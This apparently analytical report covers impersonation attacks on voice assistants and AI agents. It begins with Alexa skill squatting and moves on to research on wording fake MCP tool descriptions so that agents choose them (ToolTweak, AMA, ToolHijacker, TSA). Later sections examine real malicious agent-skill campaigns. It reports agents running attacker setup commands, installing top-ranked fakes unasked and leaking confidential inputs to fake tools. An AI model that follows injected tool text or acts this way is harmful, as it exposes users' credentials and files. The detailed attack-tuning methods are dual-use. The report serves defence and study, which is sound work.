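Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues published squatting skills in Amazon's store. They made four harmless imitations of "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", the most reviewed skill at the time. Users opened the original by saying "sleep sounds". One imitation used the same invocation name, and the others used variations such as "sleep sounds please". A fifth skill, "incredible fast sleep", served as a control because users were unlikely to open it by mistake.

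In three weeks, 325 people opened "sleep sounds please" and 200 opened the control. Users of "sleep sounds please" made about twice as many requests that the skill couldn't fulfil (1.11 per person, compared with 0.56 for the control). Across all the imitations, more than a fifth of such requests were for sounds that only the original offered, so some users clearly wanted the original. Users of "sleep sounds please" also quit immediately ten times as often as users of the control (0.61 times per person, compared with 0.06), probably because the welcome message was unfamiliar. The researchers couldn't measure what share of the original's users reached an imitation instead, because they saw only the requests that reached their own skills.

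The researchers analysed 9,582 requests that the skills received. In 52 of them the user was trying to open another skill, and in 485 the user was trying to stop the current one. A malicious skill could have exploited any of these requests. Some users were so sure that Alexa could switch skills that they swore at it when it didn't.

### Scanning the store for confusable names

Zhang and colleagues also built a scanner that a store could use to check new names. It converts each name into phonemes and calculates the cheapest way to turn one name into another by adding, removing or replacing sounds. Replacing sound α with sound β costs

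WC(α, β) = 1 − [SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

Here F is how often a sound occurs, and SF is how often one sound replaces another, in 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations from a dictionary. Swapping sounds that English speakers often interchange therefore counts as a smaller difference. In an invented example, if two vowels occur 1,000 times each and replace one another 300 times in total, the swap counts as 1 − 300/2,000 = 0.85. The scanner also adds or removes common words such as "my" and "please".

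Among 19,670 Alexa skills, 531 (2.7%) had a rival whose name was spelt differently but sounded identical or differed only by common words, which counted as a distance of zero. Allowing a distance of up to 1 raised the number to 2,630 (13%). This limit is still strict, because names that Alexa had confused in the experiments were 1.8 apart for computer-generated voices and 3.4 for human ones. On Google's much smaller market of 1,001 skills, the scanner found four. *SkillFence* (2022) proposed a practical protection against such confusion.

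Confusable names are not necessarily malicious. The scanner's most suspicious find was a skill called "me a dog fact", a name that makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" when they want the popular skill "dog fact". The scanner also found that a skill about scuba diving and another about soccer used the invocation name "space geek", which 18 skills about the universe also used. Zhang and colleagues consider the use of this name for unrelated skills deliberate, but it could also happen if developers copied someone else's project and forgot to change the name.

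### How Amazon and Google responded

Zhang and colleagues reported the attacks to both companies in February 2018, and both acknowledged that the problems were new and serious. Amazon began detecting skills that played empty recordings to stay open. According to the researchers, Amazon still had no defence against squatting in May.

The following year the German security company SRLabs got several apps, including one for horoscopes, through both companies' reviews and then altered them to ask for passwords or keep listening. Voicebot's *SR Labs Demonstrates Phishing and Eavesdropping Attacks on Amazon Echo* (2019) reports the companies' replies. Amazon said it had blocked the skill and added measures to prevent and detect such behaviour. Google removed the apps, and while it reviewed all the others on its platform, thousands of legitimate ones were unavailable for several days. SRLabs tried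 again that December and found that the attacks were still possible, according to its *Smart Spies* (2019). HKCERT's *Alexa and Google Home devices leveraged to phish and eavesdrop on users*, an alert from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, describes new methods appearing after each round of countermeasures since 2018.

Amazon gave its fullest answer in 2021, after another critical study. It said it reviews skills before publication, continually monitors live ones and blocks or "quickly" deactivates offending ones. The Next Web's *Researchers discover huge security holes in Amazon's 'skills' for Alexa* (2021) prints the full statement, which does not mention duplicate names or how many skills Amazon had removed.

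### Why did so little abuse turn up?

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, prompted this statement. They examined 90,194 skills from seven countries' stores and found many opportunities for squatters. Threatpost (2021) reports that 9,948 skills in the US store shared an invocation name with at least one other. *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa* (2021), a release from NC State, the university of several of the researchers, adds that Amazon did not check developers' names, so anyone could publish as a well-known company. Yet Lentzsch and colleagues concluded that there was "no substantial abuse of skill squatting in the real world".

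Earlier evidence is consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues found 381 pairs of skills in the store that Alexa might confuse. Eight pairs looked worth examining more closely, and none was clearly deliberate. In one pair, people who wanted "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, could end up with "Fish Geek", and a reviewer complained of hearing that some fish have fangs.

Amazon's vetting is unlikely to be the main reason. All the squatting skills that Zhang and colleagues submitted passed. Lentzsch and colleagues got a skill approved and then changed it to ask users for more information, which was possible because a skill's code runs on its developer's server. They also say Amazon relied on human reviewers to spot misused trademarks. Monitoring of live skills may have stopped or discouraged some attackers, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how many without the company's figures.

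Researchers may also have missed some abuse. They can scan names, but a name seldom proves intent, and they cannot inspect code on someone else's server. Zhang and colleagues said they had "little idea" whether criminals were using the attacks. A squatter who asked only a few users for a password could have gone unnoticed in all of these studies. Large-scale theft would have been harder to hide, because victims complain when money goes missing. Voicebot knew of no reported victims in 2019, and The Next Web knew of no malicious exploitation in 2021.

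The most plausible explanation is that squatting did not pay, although none of these studies measured its profits. In the trial with sleep sounds, four imitations of the store's most reviewed skill attracted at most 872 people in three weeks, about 42 a day, and some of them may have chosen the imitation on purpose. A criminal would have had to persuade them to say a password aloud or enter it on a phone before complaints got the skill removed. Fraudulent emails reach far more people for less effort. Many of the easiest names to imitate were also worthless to a thief. *SkillVet* (2021), which covered 112,029 skills, found that games and trivia had the most reused names, and that the most common name, "Cat Facts", occurred 171 times.

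### What carries over to AI agents

Kumar and colleagues looked for recurring errors in much the same way that Churilov later looked for invented package names. In both cases, the error is mostly harmless until somebody registers the wrong name.

The weaknesses in the stores' defences could also affect AI agents. Google's filter blocked "please" but let "plese" through, and any check that looks for particular spellings has the same weakness. Reviewing a skill before publication did not help once the developer changed the code on the server, and a developer who hosts an MCP server can change its code in the same way. Google's start-up sound failed as proof of identity because any skill could play it, just as a cloned shop can display the security badge from the original shop's page.

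Other findings apply less well to agents based on language models. Alexa's errors came from the sounds of words, and many recurred across speakers and repeated trials. Language models' errors depend more on wording. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, small changes in a request changed how often a coding assistant searched for the right address. A squatter therefore has to test more phrasings and retest them when a new model comes out.

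Alexa also matched little more than the name. A squatter did not need a convincing description because the matching process ignored descriptions, and Alexa could not detect that "capital one please" did not belong to a bank. An agent can weigh the description and other evidence before it acts, which gives it a chance to reject a fake. But the attacker writes the description and can use it to mislead the agent.

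The biggest difference between voice assistants and AI agents is the potential profit for attackers. A voice skill could do little except talk, so the attacker still had to trick the user into giving something away. An attacker with a malicious package or a cloned shop often needs nothing more from the user once the agent has acted. If squatters left Alexa alone because the returns were poor, they have less reason to avoid agents.

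## Can a fake tool be described so that an agent prefers it to the genuine one?

Unlike Alexa, AI agents read descriptions when they choose a tool. In several experiments, researchers worded a fake tool's description so that agents picked it over the genuine one in more than 80% of requests. But the researchers had nearly always placed the fake among the agent's tools beforehand, so these rates don't measure how often a fake would get there in practice.

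### What the agent can see

An agent's software collects each tool's name, description and list of inputs from the connected MCP servers. It sends this text to the language model along with the user's request, and the model outputs the name of the tool to call.

The model has little besides a tool's description to judge it by. It can't read the code of a tool that runs on the developer's own server, and after a call it sees only the message the tool returns. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, point out that a fake can therefore do the job properly and also do something harmful. A fake database tool could add a new customer as requested, report success and send a copy of the record to the attacker.

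The text doesn't prove who supplies the tool either. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) notes that MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers can offer tools with the same name.

Models can also react strongly to trivial details in this text. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) offered a choice between two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names, and the selection rates differed drastically. The researchers suspect the model treats the number as a ranking.

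### The attacker's problem

People phrase the same task in many ways. One user asks for today's weather and another asks whether it will rain later, so the attacker needs a description that wins for the whole range of requests. It should also stay close to the genuine description, or a user or reviewer may notice. Dai and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

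maximise over d′: Pr[M(q, D ∪ {d′}) = d′], with q drawn from Q

subject to: Δ(d′, d) ≤ η

Here d is the genuine tool's description and d′ is the fake's. Q is the set of requests that express the same task, and q is one of them. D contains the descriptions of all the agent's tools except the fake, including d. M is the model's choice after reading the request and the descriptions. Δ measures the difference in meaning between the fake's description and the genuine one, and η is the largest difference the attacker will accept. If Q consists of ten equally likely phrasings and the model picks the fake for eight of them, the probability is 0.8.

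An attacker usually can't calculate the best wording, because the only feedback is which tool the agent picked. But anyone can run their own agent and test descriptions on it.

### Commands, advertising and trial and error

The crudest method is to put a command in the fake tool's description telling the model to choose it. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and a person who reads the description can easily spot it. Cline, a coding assistant, shows users the server's name, the tool's name and the description before a call, so an obvious command may expose the fake.

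Advertising language is less conspicuous. *MPMA* (2025) tests a method called GAPMA, in which a language model rewrites the description in an advertising style and then tones down the result. Claims of authority worked best, and emotional appeals worked relatively poorly. The average success rate ranged from 22.19% on GPT-4o to 91.88% on Gemini.

These rates are not very stable. When Dai and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ten requests per tool, GAPMA's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 0% to 90% for a tool that tells the time and fell from 100% to 60% for a search tool.

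Attackers can improve on a fixed style by testing. They show the fake tool's description, alongside those of genuine tools, to a surrogate agent, which is their own stand-in for the target. They see which tool it picks and have a language model revise the description based on the result. The best-known methods all work roughly this way but differ in what they assume the attacker knows.

### How much the attacker has to know

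*ToolTweak* assumes that the attacker is a supplier on a tool marketplace who can read every rival's description, see how often agents call each tool and obtain a sample of users' requests. In each of ten rounds, a model proposes a new name and description for the attacker's tool, and the usage figures show whether they helped. The paper tests the attack on ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, each with five suitable tools and 100 requests.

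Before the ToolTweak attack, agents chose each of five similar tools about 20% of the time. The attack raised the manipulated tool's share to 81.6% on DeepSeek Chat, but only to 34.0% on Llama 3.1. An attacker who knew neither the requests nor the rival tools reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one with full knowledge.

A much simpler trick beat ToolTweak on five of the six models. The researchers added the same few sentences to each description, claiming that the tool was the most effective available, that OpenAI trusted it and that more than 100,000 people used it. On Grok 3 Mini, this had a success rate of 89.5%, compared with 50.7% for ToolTweak. The rate dropped to 22.7% when the model first restated all the descriptions in neutral language, so the claims had clearly raised it.

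Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, tested directly how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Their method, AMA for short, generates fake tools in batches, measures how often a surrogate agent calls each one, and breeds new versions from the best. It scores each version by

V = p + λ(p − p₀)

where p is the share of requests in which the agent calls this version, p₀ is the share for the version it came from, and λ sets the weight of the improvement. A version that has improved quickly can therefore survive even if others still do slightly better.

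When the attacker knew the agent's field of work and its tools, four models called the fake tool in 81% to 95% of cases. Without that knowledge, one fake had to suit every kind of agent, and the rate fell to 39% on Qwen2.5 and 23% on GPT-4o-mini, though it was still 83% on Gemma 3 and 77% on Llama 3.3.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack on agents with too many tools for the model to read at once. In these agents, a search program called a retriever compares the request with all the tool descriptions and passes the closest ones, usually five in these tests, to the model. The attacker knows the task to target, but can't see the agent's tools, query the agent or find out which model it uses.

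ToolHijacker's description of the fake tool has two halves. The first resembles requests that users are likely to make, so that the retriever finds the tool. The second is a command that the attacker has refined on a surrogate model. In one test on GPT-4o, the retriever found the fake every time with the first half alone, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. With the second half alone, the retriever found it in 65% of cases and the model chose it in 63%. With both halves, the model chose it in 99% of cases.

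The full experiment covered seven tasks in each of two tool libraries, with 100 phrasings per task. GPT-4o chose the fake tool in 96.43% of requests when the library had 199 tools and in 85.14% when it had 9,650.

### A fake that doesn't look like one

ToolHijacker's weakness is that its descriptions still contain commands. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues presented the tool-spoofing attack (TSA), which aims for descriptions nobody would find odd. They assume the attacker has no access to the target agent, its instructions, its users' requests or its exact list of tools. The attacker knows how MCP works, collects public tools to practise on, then publishes the fake in an open directory.

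TSA begins with ten variants of the genuine tool's description, eight of which include a sentence urging the agent to choose the tool. A surrogate agent running on Llama 3.3 70B then receives a request and chooses the genuine tool, the fake, one of several other tools or none. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, rewrites the fake's description based on that choice and on examples of descriptions that worked and failed. It makes bigger changes if nothing has worked for a while, and only minor edits once the agent starts choosing the fake.

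The method uses perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, as a proxy for the difference in meaning, Δ. It favors descriptions that read more smoothly than the original. In one published example, the finished description differs from the genuine one mainly by calling the tool reliable and precise. The search takes about four and a half minutes per task.

Dai and colleagues used three collections of tools and tasks:

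- MetaTool has 199 tools, mostly former ChatGPT plugins.
- MCP-Atlas has 220 tools from 36 real servers, and its tasks require several calls.
- TSABench, which the researchers compiled themselves, has 144 tools from real servers.

In the main tests, the agent chose from 10 to 20 tools. TSA succeeded in 83.23% of cases on average. This average seems to come from tests on the same Llama model that had guided the rewriting, but TSA did almost as well on four models that weren't used in the rewriting. Its best result was 92.13% on GPT-5, which picked the right tool 91% of the time when there was no fake. The table compares TSA with older methods on these four models and shows how suspicious people found the descriptions, from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious).

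| Method | Average success with 10 tools (%) | Average success with 20 tools (%) | Average suspicion rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag marking the description as important | 47.60 | 47.51 | 2.57 |
| GAPMA | 39.27 | 35.63 | 3.90 |
| AMA | 64.72 | 62.85 | 3.81 |
| ToolHijacker | 67.73 | 68.35 | 2.68 |
| TSA | 81.91 | 80.40 | 4.00 |

An agent choosing at random between a genuine tool and an equally suitable fake would pick the fake about half the time. GAPMA's 39% is below that rate, so it is no evidence that its advertising language helps. TSA's 82% is only about 32 points above it.

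A test with several genuine tools provides stronger evidence for TSA. The agent chose the fake 88.65% of the time against one suitable tool, 79.14% against two and 75.88% against three, where random choice would give 50%, 33% and 25%. The formula that Affonso used for shopping agents makes these results comparable. If the fake and n genuine tools would otherwise have equal scores, and the description adds B to the fake's score, the agent picks the fake with probability e^B / (e^B + n). The three results correspond to B values of about 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2. The description's effect thus seems to be about the same regardless of the number of genuine tools, and by this formula the agent would still pick the fake almost half the time against nine equally suitable tools.

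To get the suspicion ranks, Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online and used 20 sets of six descriptions, one genuine and five manipulated. Five people ranked each set. Genuine descriptions had an average rank of 4.03 and TSA's had 4.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. People ranked only the important tag and ToolHijacker as significantly more suspicious than the genuine text.

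A study this small could have missed a modest difference. But GAPMA and AMA also passed, which suggests that writing a natural-sounding description is fairly easy. TSA stands out because it also gets the agent to choose the fake tool. Automatic detectors rarely flagged TSA's descriptions either.

### Do newer models resist?

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Shi and colleagues attacked models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Mo and colleagues attacked models about as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sneh and colleagues mostly used small or cheap models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in the TSA study is the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, from August 2026. TSA succeeded on it in 75.18% of cases, only slightly less often than on its predecessor, Qwen3.

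*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares how older and newer models handle attacks through the tools that web pages offer to agents. For the five attacks that relied on the fake tool's description, average success fell from 53% on GPT-4o to 37% on GPT-5.4, and from 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% on Claude Opus 4.6. But one of the five worked slightly better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and another worked half the time on Opus 4.6. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the newer models.

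In a test from November 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues separated the effects of a tool's name, description and inputs. They gave each of five models one genuine tool, which fetches a dataset and stores it, and one fake from another server. They phrased the request in ten ways and repeated each phrasing five times. The fake's name was either identical to the genuine tool's or unrelated to the task. Its description was unrelated, copied, or a version of the original with added claims of official approval and security. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model chose the fake when the fake accepted the same inputs as the genuine tool. The rows with an unrelated name are averages over five such names.

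| Fake's name and description | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated name, copied description | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval | 0 | 70 | 46 | 25 | 20 |
| Same name, copied description | 6 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Same name, claims of approval | 26 | 100 | 70 | 96 | 100 |

Claims of approval clearly helped a fake with an unrelated name, even on GPT-5.4. But these fakes had a disadvantage that a real attacker would avoid, because their names contained no word related to data or storage. TSA was tested under more plausible conditions, so the lower rates here don't show that newer models would resist it.

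The rates for exact copies are hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that sees two identical entries has no basis for preferring either, so a rate of 100% may reflect something like the order of the list. Some systems also block this attack. In the ToolTweak experiments, Gemini sometimes copied a rival's name when it failed to make its own tool more popular, but the software rejected duplicates.

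The models' choices depended on a tool's inputs as much as on its name and description. No model chose the fake when it had the same name and description as the genuine tool but required unrelated inputs. An attacker therefore has to copy the whole interface, which is easy because servers publish it.

Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use when one was an exact copy of the other (94% of trials). Asking keeps the agent from silently choosing the fake, but it helps only if users can see which server each tool comes from and know which one to trust. Adding claims of approval to the copy made Claude ask less often and choose the fake more often. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

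### Getting installed and doing harm

According to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool works only if a user installs it, the agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. The success rates above measure only selection, and a fake that nobody has installed cannot succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people use a genuine database tool and one in 500 of them also installs the fake. Even if agents chose the fake every time, only 100 people would be at risk. No experiment described here measured the share of users who install a fake. Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server and reached 100% success in Cline, but they acted as the user themselves.

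Getting a fake tool installed may be easier than it sounds, because a server's tools are installed together. A user who wants a server's calendar tool may also get its fake database tool. The developer can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the server. For agents that search a large library, the fake only has to be in the library and be returned by the retriever. In ToolHijacker's test with 9,650 tools, the retriever returned the fake in more than 95% of cases, though the researchers had added it to the library themselves.

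An agent can pick an installed fake on any request. If it does so 25% of the time, and each choice is independent, the probability that it calls the fake at least once in ten requests is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Real choices are less random. In the main test by Anbiaee and colleagues, where the fake had an unrelated name and claimed approval, Qwen3.7 Max picked it every time for two of the ten phrasings and never for the other eight. So a user who always words a request the same way may never reach the fake, but one who varies the wording probably will.

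An agent may call a fake tool and still not do what the attacker wants. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built fakes whose replies tried to make the agent send private files, change settings or derail its own reasoning. The fake seems to have replaced the genuine tool in these tests instead of competing with it, which makes a call more likely. GPT-5 called the fakes in 65% to 76% of tasks but never sent the files or changed the settings. The attack did succeed in 22% of the tasks designed to derail its reasoning. It worked far more often on GLM-4.6, the model on which the researchers had developed it, achieving the three kinds of goal in 74% of tasks on average.

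GPT-5's caution protects users only when the attacker needs further help from the agent. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool running on the user's computer has the same access to files as the agent. Its code can therefore steal a password without persuading the agent of anything. The agent may also give data away when it calls the tool. In the experiments by Mo and colleagues, the fake tools listed personal details as inputs, and the models that called them nearly always filled these in, even though the models' instructions marked the details as confidential.

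## Are lookalike tools and agent skills already in circulation?

Yes, security companies and academic researchers found hundreds of malicious agent skills in public registries in 2026, many of them posing as popular products. It is less clear how often an agent, rather than a person, chose them.

A person may find a fake skill in a registry and install it. An agent may install one because the user asked for a skill to do some job without naming a particular one. Once a fake is installed, an agent may select it over a genuine skill that does the same thing. If a person chose the fake, the case is ordinary software fraud, and a more careful agent could only have limited the damage afterwards.

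### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can open files and execute commands, and it gets most of its skills from the ClawHub marketplace. *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, from the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

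Twenty-nine of the skills had names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software. Another 17 were advertised as ways to connect the agent to Google's office programs, and 111 as cryptocurrency tools. Many didn't imitate a particular product but were still disguised, such as malware advertised as a tool for summarising YouTube videos.

The instructions looked professional but told the reader to install another program first. On Windows, this was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The skills themselves contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) notes that no antivirus engine flagged the file for a fake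 "Yahoo Finance" skill.

By February 16, Koi's count had risen to 824 out of more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the campaign at 1,184 skills or more, while VirusTotal counted 314 from one publisher. These figures can't be added because Koi and VirusTotal list the same malicious Windows file and evidently counted many of the same skills. Koi gives no install figures.

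People probably chose most of these skills, since VirusTotal says most users find and install skills on ClawHub. Koi's report, written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, describes agents fetching skills themselves but doesn't indicate how often this happens.

The agent's judgement mattered more after installation, when the agent read the instruction to install the extra program. Trend Micro found that OpenClaw running on GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. When running on Claude Opus 4.5, OpenClaw recognised the trick and stopped.

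ClawHub then began scanning skills, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious ones that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for stock traders, and reused the ClawHavoc trick with a new server. Another, "money-radar", presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokerages. It made the agent recommend products through links that earned a commission for the skill's publisher, who could change the products at any time.

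### Faked popularity

Researchers also published test skills on ClawHub to see how many users they could reach. The security company Silverfort uploaded a skill for managing Outlook email that secretly reported the user's name and network domain. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that a flaw in ClawHub let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. The researchers used more than 20,000 fake downloads to push their skill to the top of its category. It then ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities, though some of those runs may have come from the same users. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report in March.

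Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the fake, saying it had the highest score, which depends partly on downloads. This is a clear case of an agent choosing an impostor from a public registry, but it is a single demonstration by the company that built the fake.

When agents in the experiments by Spira and colleagues did not guess a skill's name, they searched ClawHub and installed the top result without showing the user a list. If agents generally behave this way, an attacker who fakes a high ranking can get a skill installed without persuading anyone to choose it.

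Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had earlier used bots to push a test skill's download counter above 4,000, according to ClawSouls, a blog on OpenClaw. Paubox's *malicious crypto skills compromise openclaw ai assistant users* reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded the skill within eight hours. If both figures cover the same period, the counter showed about 250 downloads for every real one.

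### Borrowed publisher names

ClawHub also lists plugins, which add code to an agent. Some plugin names begin with a namespace, such as "@openclaw". In June, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins under "@openclaw" and "@clawhub" that belonged to unrelated accounts, a practice they call scope squatting. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that 557 of the 1,508 plugins had a namespace prefix. The 23 were about 4% of those.

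ClawHub's rules required a package's prefix to match its owner, but ClawHub did not enforce them consistently. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* traces the problem to already published packages. According to HEAL Security, by June 19 ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins, which came from 15 accounts, and set up a process for disputing names.

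Manifold reviewed the plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Some of the developers may have thought "@openclaw" meant "made for OpenClaw" and not intended to deceive anyone. But a plugin called "@openclaw/security-gate" still looks official to both people and agents. Underhill does not say how many people or agents installed the plugins.

### Clean copies that turned malicious

On July 2, 2026, somebody copied the entire code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account called "getpaperclipai" (the real account is "paperclipai"). Three days later, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. They were still harmless, which let them build up installs and a reputation. The attacker added a malicious setup guide on July 11, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

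The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide included instructions for the agent to download and run a program, and it described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

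The same attacker published two malicious Python packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, until Zenity Labs came across them while testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of users and says it doesn't know how many victims there were. On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. Such similar figures would be unlikely if users had picked the skills individually, so most installs probably included all six and were counted six times. On that basis, 1.7 million would be about 280,000 installs of the set.

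Even that number includes installs from before July 11, repeated installs by the same user and any that the attacker faked. Many people who installed the skills may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not say whether people or agents chose the skills, but the agent itself read the setup guide and ran the malicious command.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for future attacks.

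### "Improved" versions of popular skills

In late November, AIR Security described a campaign it calls TrojanPony. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that since July an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills for coding agents, with names like "ponytail-improved". The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them.

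The copies also included a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, along with a malicious file that the updater loads when it starts. That file made Windows' built-in antivirus ignore certain folders and then installed a trojan, MopsStealer, which can fetch other programs that steal passwords. One copy started the updater during installation, and another started it every time the skill was used.

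AIR Security counted 487 affected public repositories, or code projects, on November 26. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, breaks the number down:

- 413 were forks of the malicious skills, meaning copies of a project under other GitHub accounts.
- 51 offered a fake PC version of the game GTA VI.
- 20 belonged to a real developer whose projects the attacker had hijacked.
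- 3 were fake AI desktop apps.

The forks kept the malware available after the attacker's account disappeared, but they don't show how many computers it infected. Forks can also be faked, and bots made 50 of the copies of the supposed game. Five of the malicious repositories had a combined 2,482 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and AIR Security suspects that the attacker inflated these too. One fake skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security checks, as Zahn also reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

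IT之家 describes users downloading the copies because of the promised improvements. It does not mention agents choosing them, though an agent told to find the best version of a skill might well choose a copy because of the word "improved".

A user could also end up with both the original and the copy. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested 193 pairs of similar skills and found that adding the second skill reduced use of the original by 20.1 percentage points in Claude Code and 18.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The study covered ordinary skills, not attacks, but an impostor with a similar name and description would probably divert requests in the same way. It is unclear from the accounts of TrojanPony whether this happened.

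### How common are malicious skills?

Most of the figures above come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi and Silverfort used their reports to introduce their own free scanners. These companies have an incentive to lead with the largest number, even when they explain its limits, as Zenity Labs did. Their evidence that particular skills were malicious is stronger, because they published technical details that others can check, and the registries removed the skills.

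Academic researchers have made broader counts. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index projects on GitHub. Software flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, a manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. A single attacker, who used a template to imitate brands, was responsible for about 85 of these (54.1%). The registries removed all 157.

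*Technical Report* (2026), another study of agent skills, found 76 malicious ones among 3,984 from major marketplaces. The table compares these results with Koi's.

| Count | Where | Skills examined | Malicious | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9 |
| Koi, February 16 | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7 |
| *Technical Report* | Major marketplaces | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9 |
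| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16 |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 70, partly because ClawHub was the target of a mass campaign at the time. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it. Their method misses some attacks. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and a skill like the Paperclip copies would have passed if they had tested it before it turned malicious.

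Counts based only on automatic warnings are less reliable. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, but manual review confirmed only 400. Also, not every malicious skill is an impostor in the same sense as a cloned product. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills hid their real purpose behind a harmless cover story.

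Similar names are even weaker evidence of an attack. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) found 94,837 distinct skill names in a collection of plugins, and 28% of them appeared in more than one plugin. About 300 owners had a skill called "code-reviewer", which is the obvious name for a skill that reviews code.

Some MCP servers also have lookalike names. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified 408 groups of packages whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different developers. An attacker could easily hide among them, but the figure does not show how many packages are impostors.

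### Why skills attracted criminals when Alexa didn't

Researchers found almost no abuse of skill squatting on Alexa, where a fake skill had to persuade the user to reveal a password. The attackers behind ClawHavoc and the Paperclip copies could directly target the passwords, cloud access keys and cryptocurrency wallets on the user's computer. Ready-made malware that steals them is cheap to rent.

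Some of the apparent difference may come from better detection. The files of an agent skill are usually public, while researchers couldn't inspect the code of an Alexa skill. Impostor MCP servers that run on their developers' machines could be as hard to find as impostor Alexa skills.

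## How do fake shops and companies get into an assistant's recommendations?

A fake shop only has to be on the web, whereas a fake tool has to be installed before it can do anything. An assistant such as ChatGPT may find the shop when a user asks where to buy something, and then recommend it. An agent that does the buying itself starts with the same kind of search. Most of the evidence suggests that fakes reach assistants through live search, and many models that find a fake in their search results recommend it as readily as a real business.

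### From web page to recommendation

A search engine visits web pages and stores their text in an index before anyone asks a question. It indexes a cloned shop the same way as a genuine one, unless something marks the clone as fraudulent.

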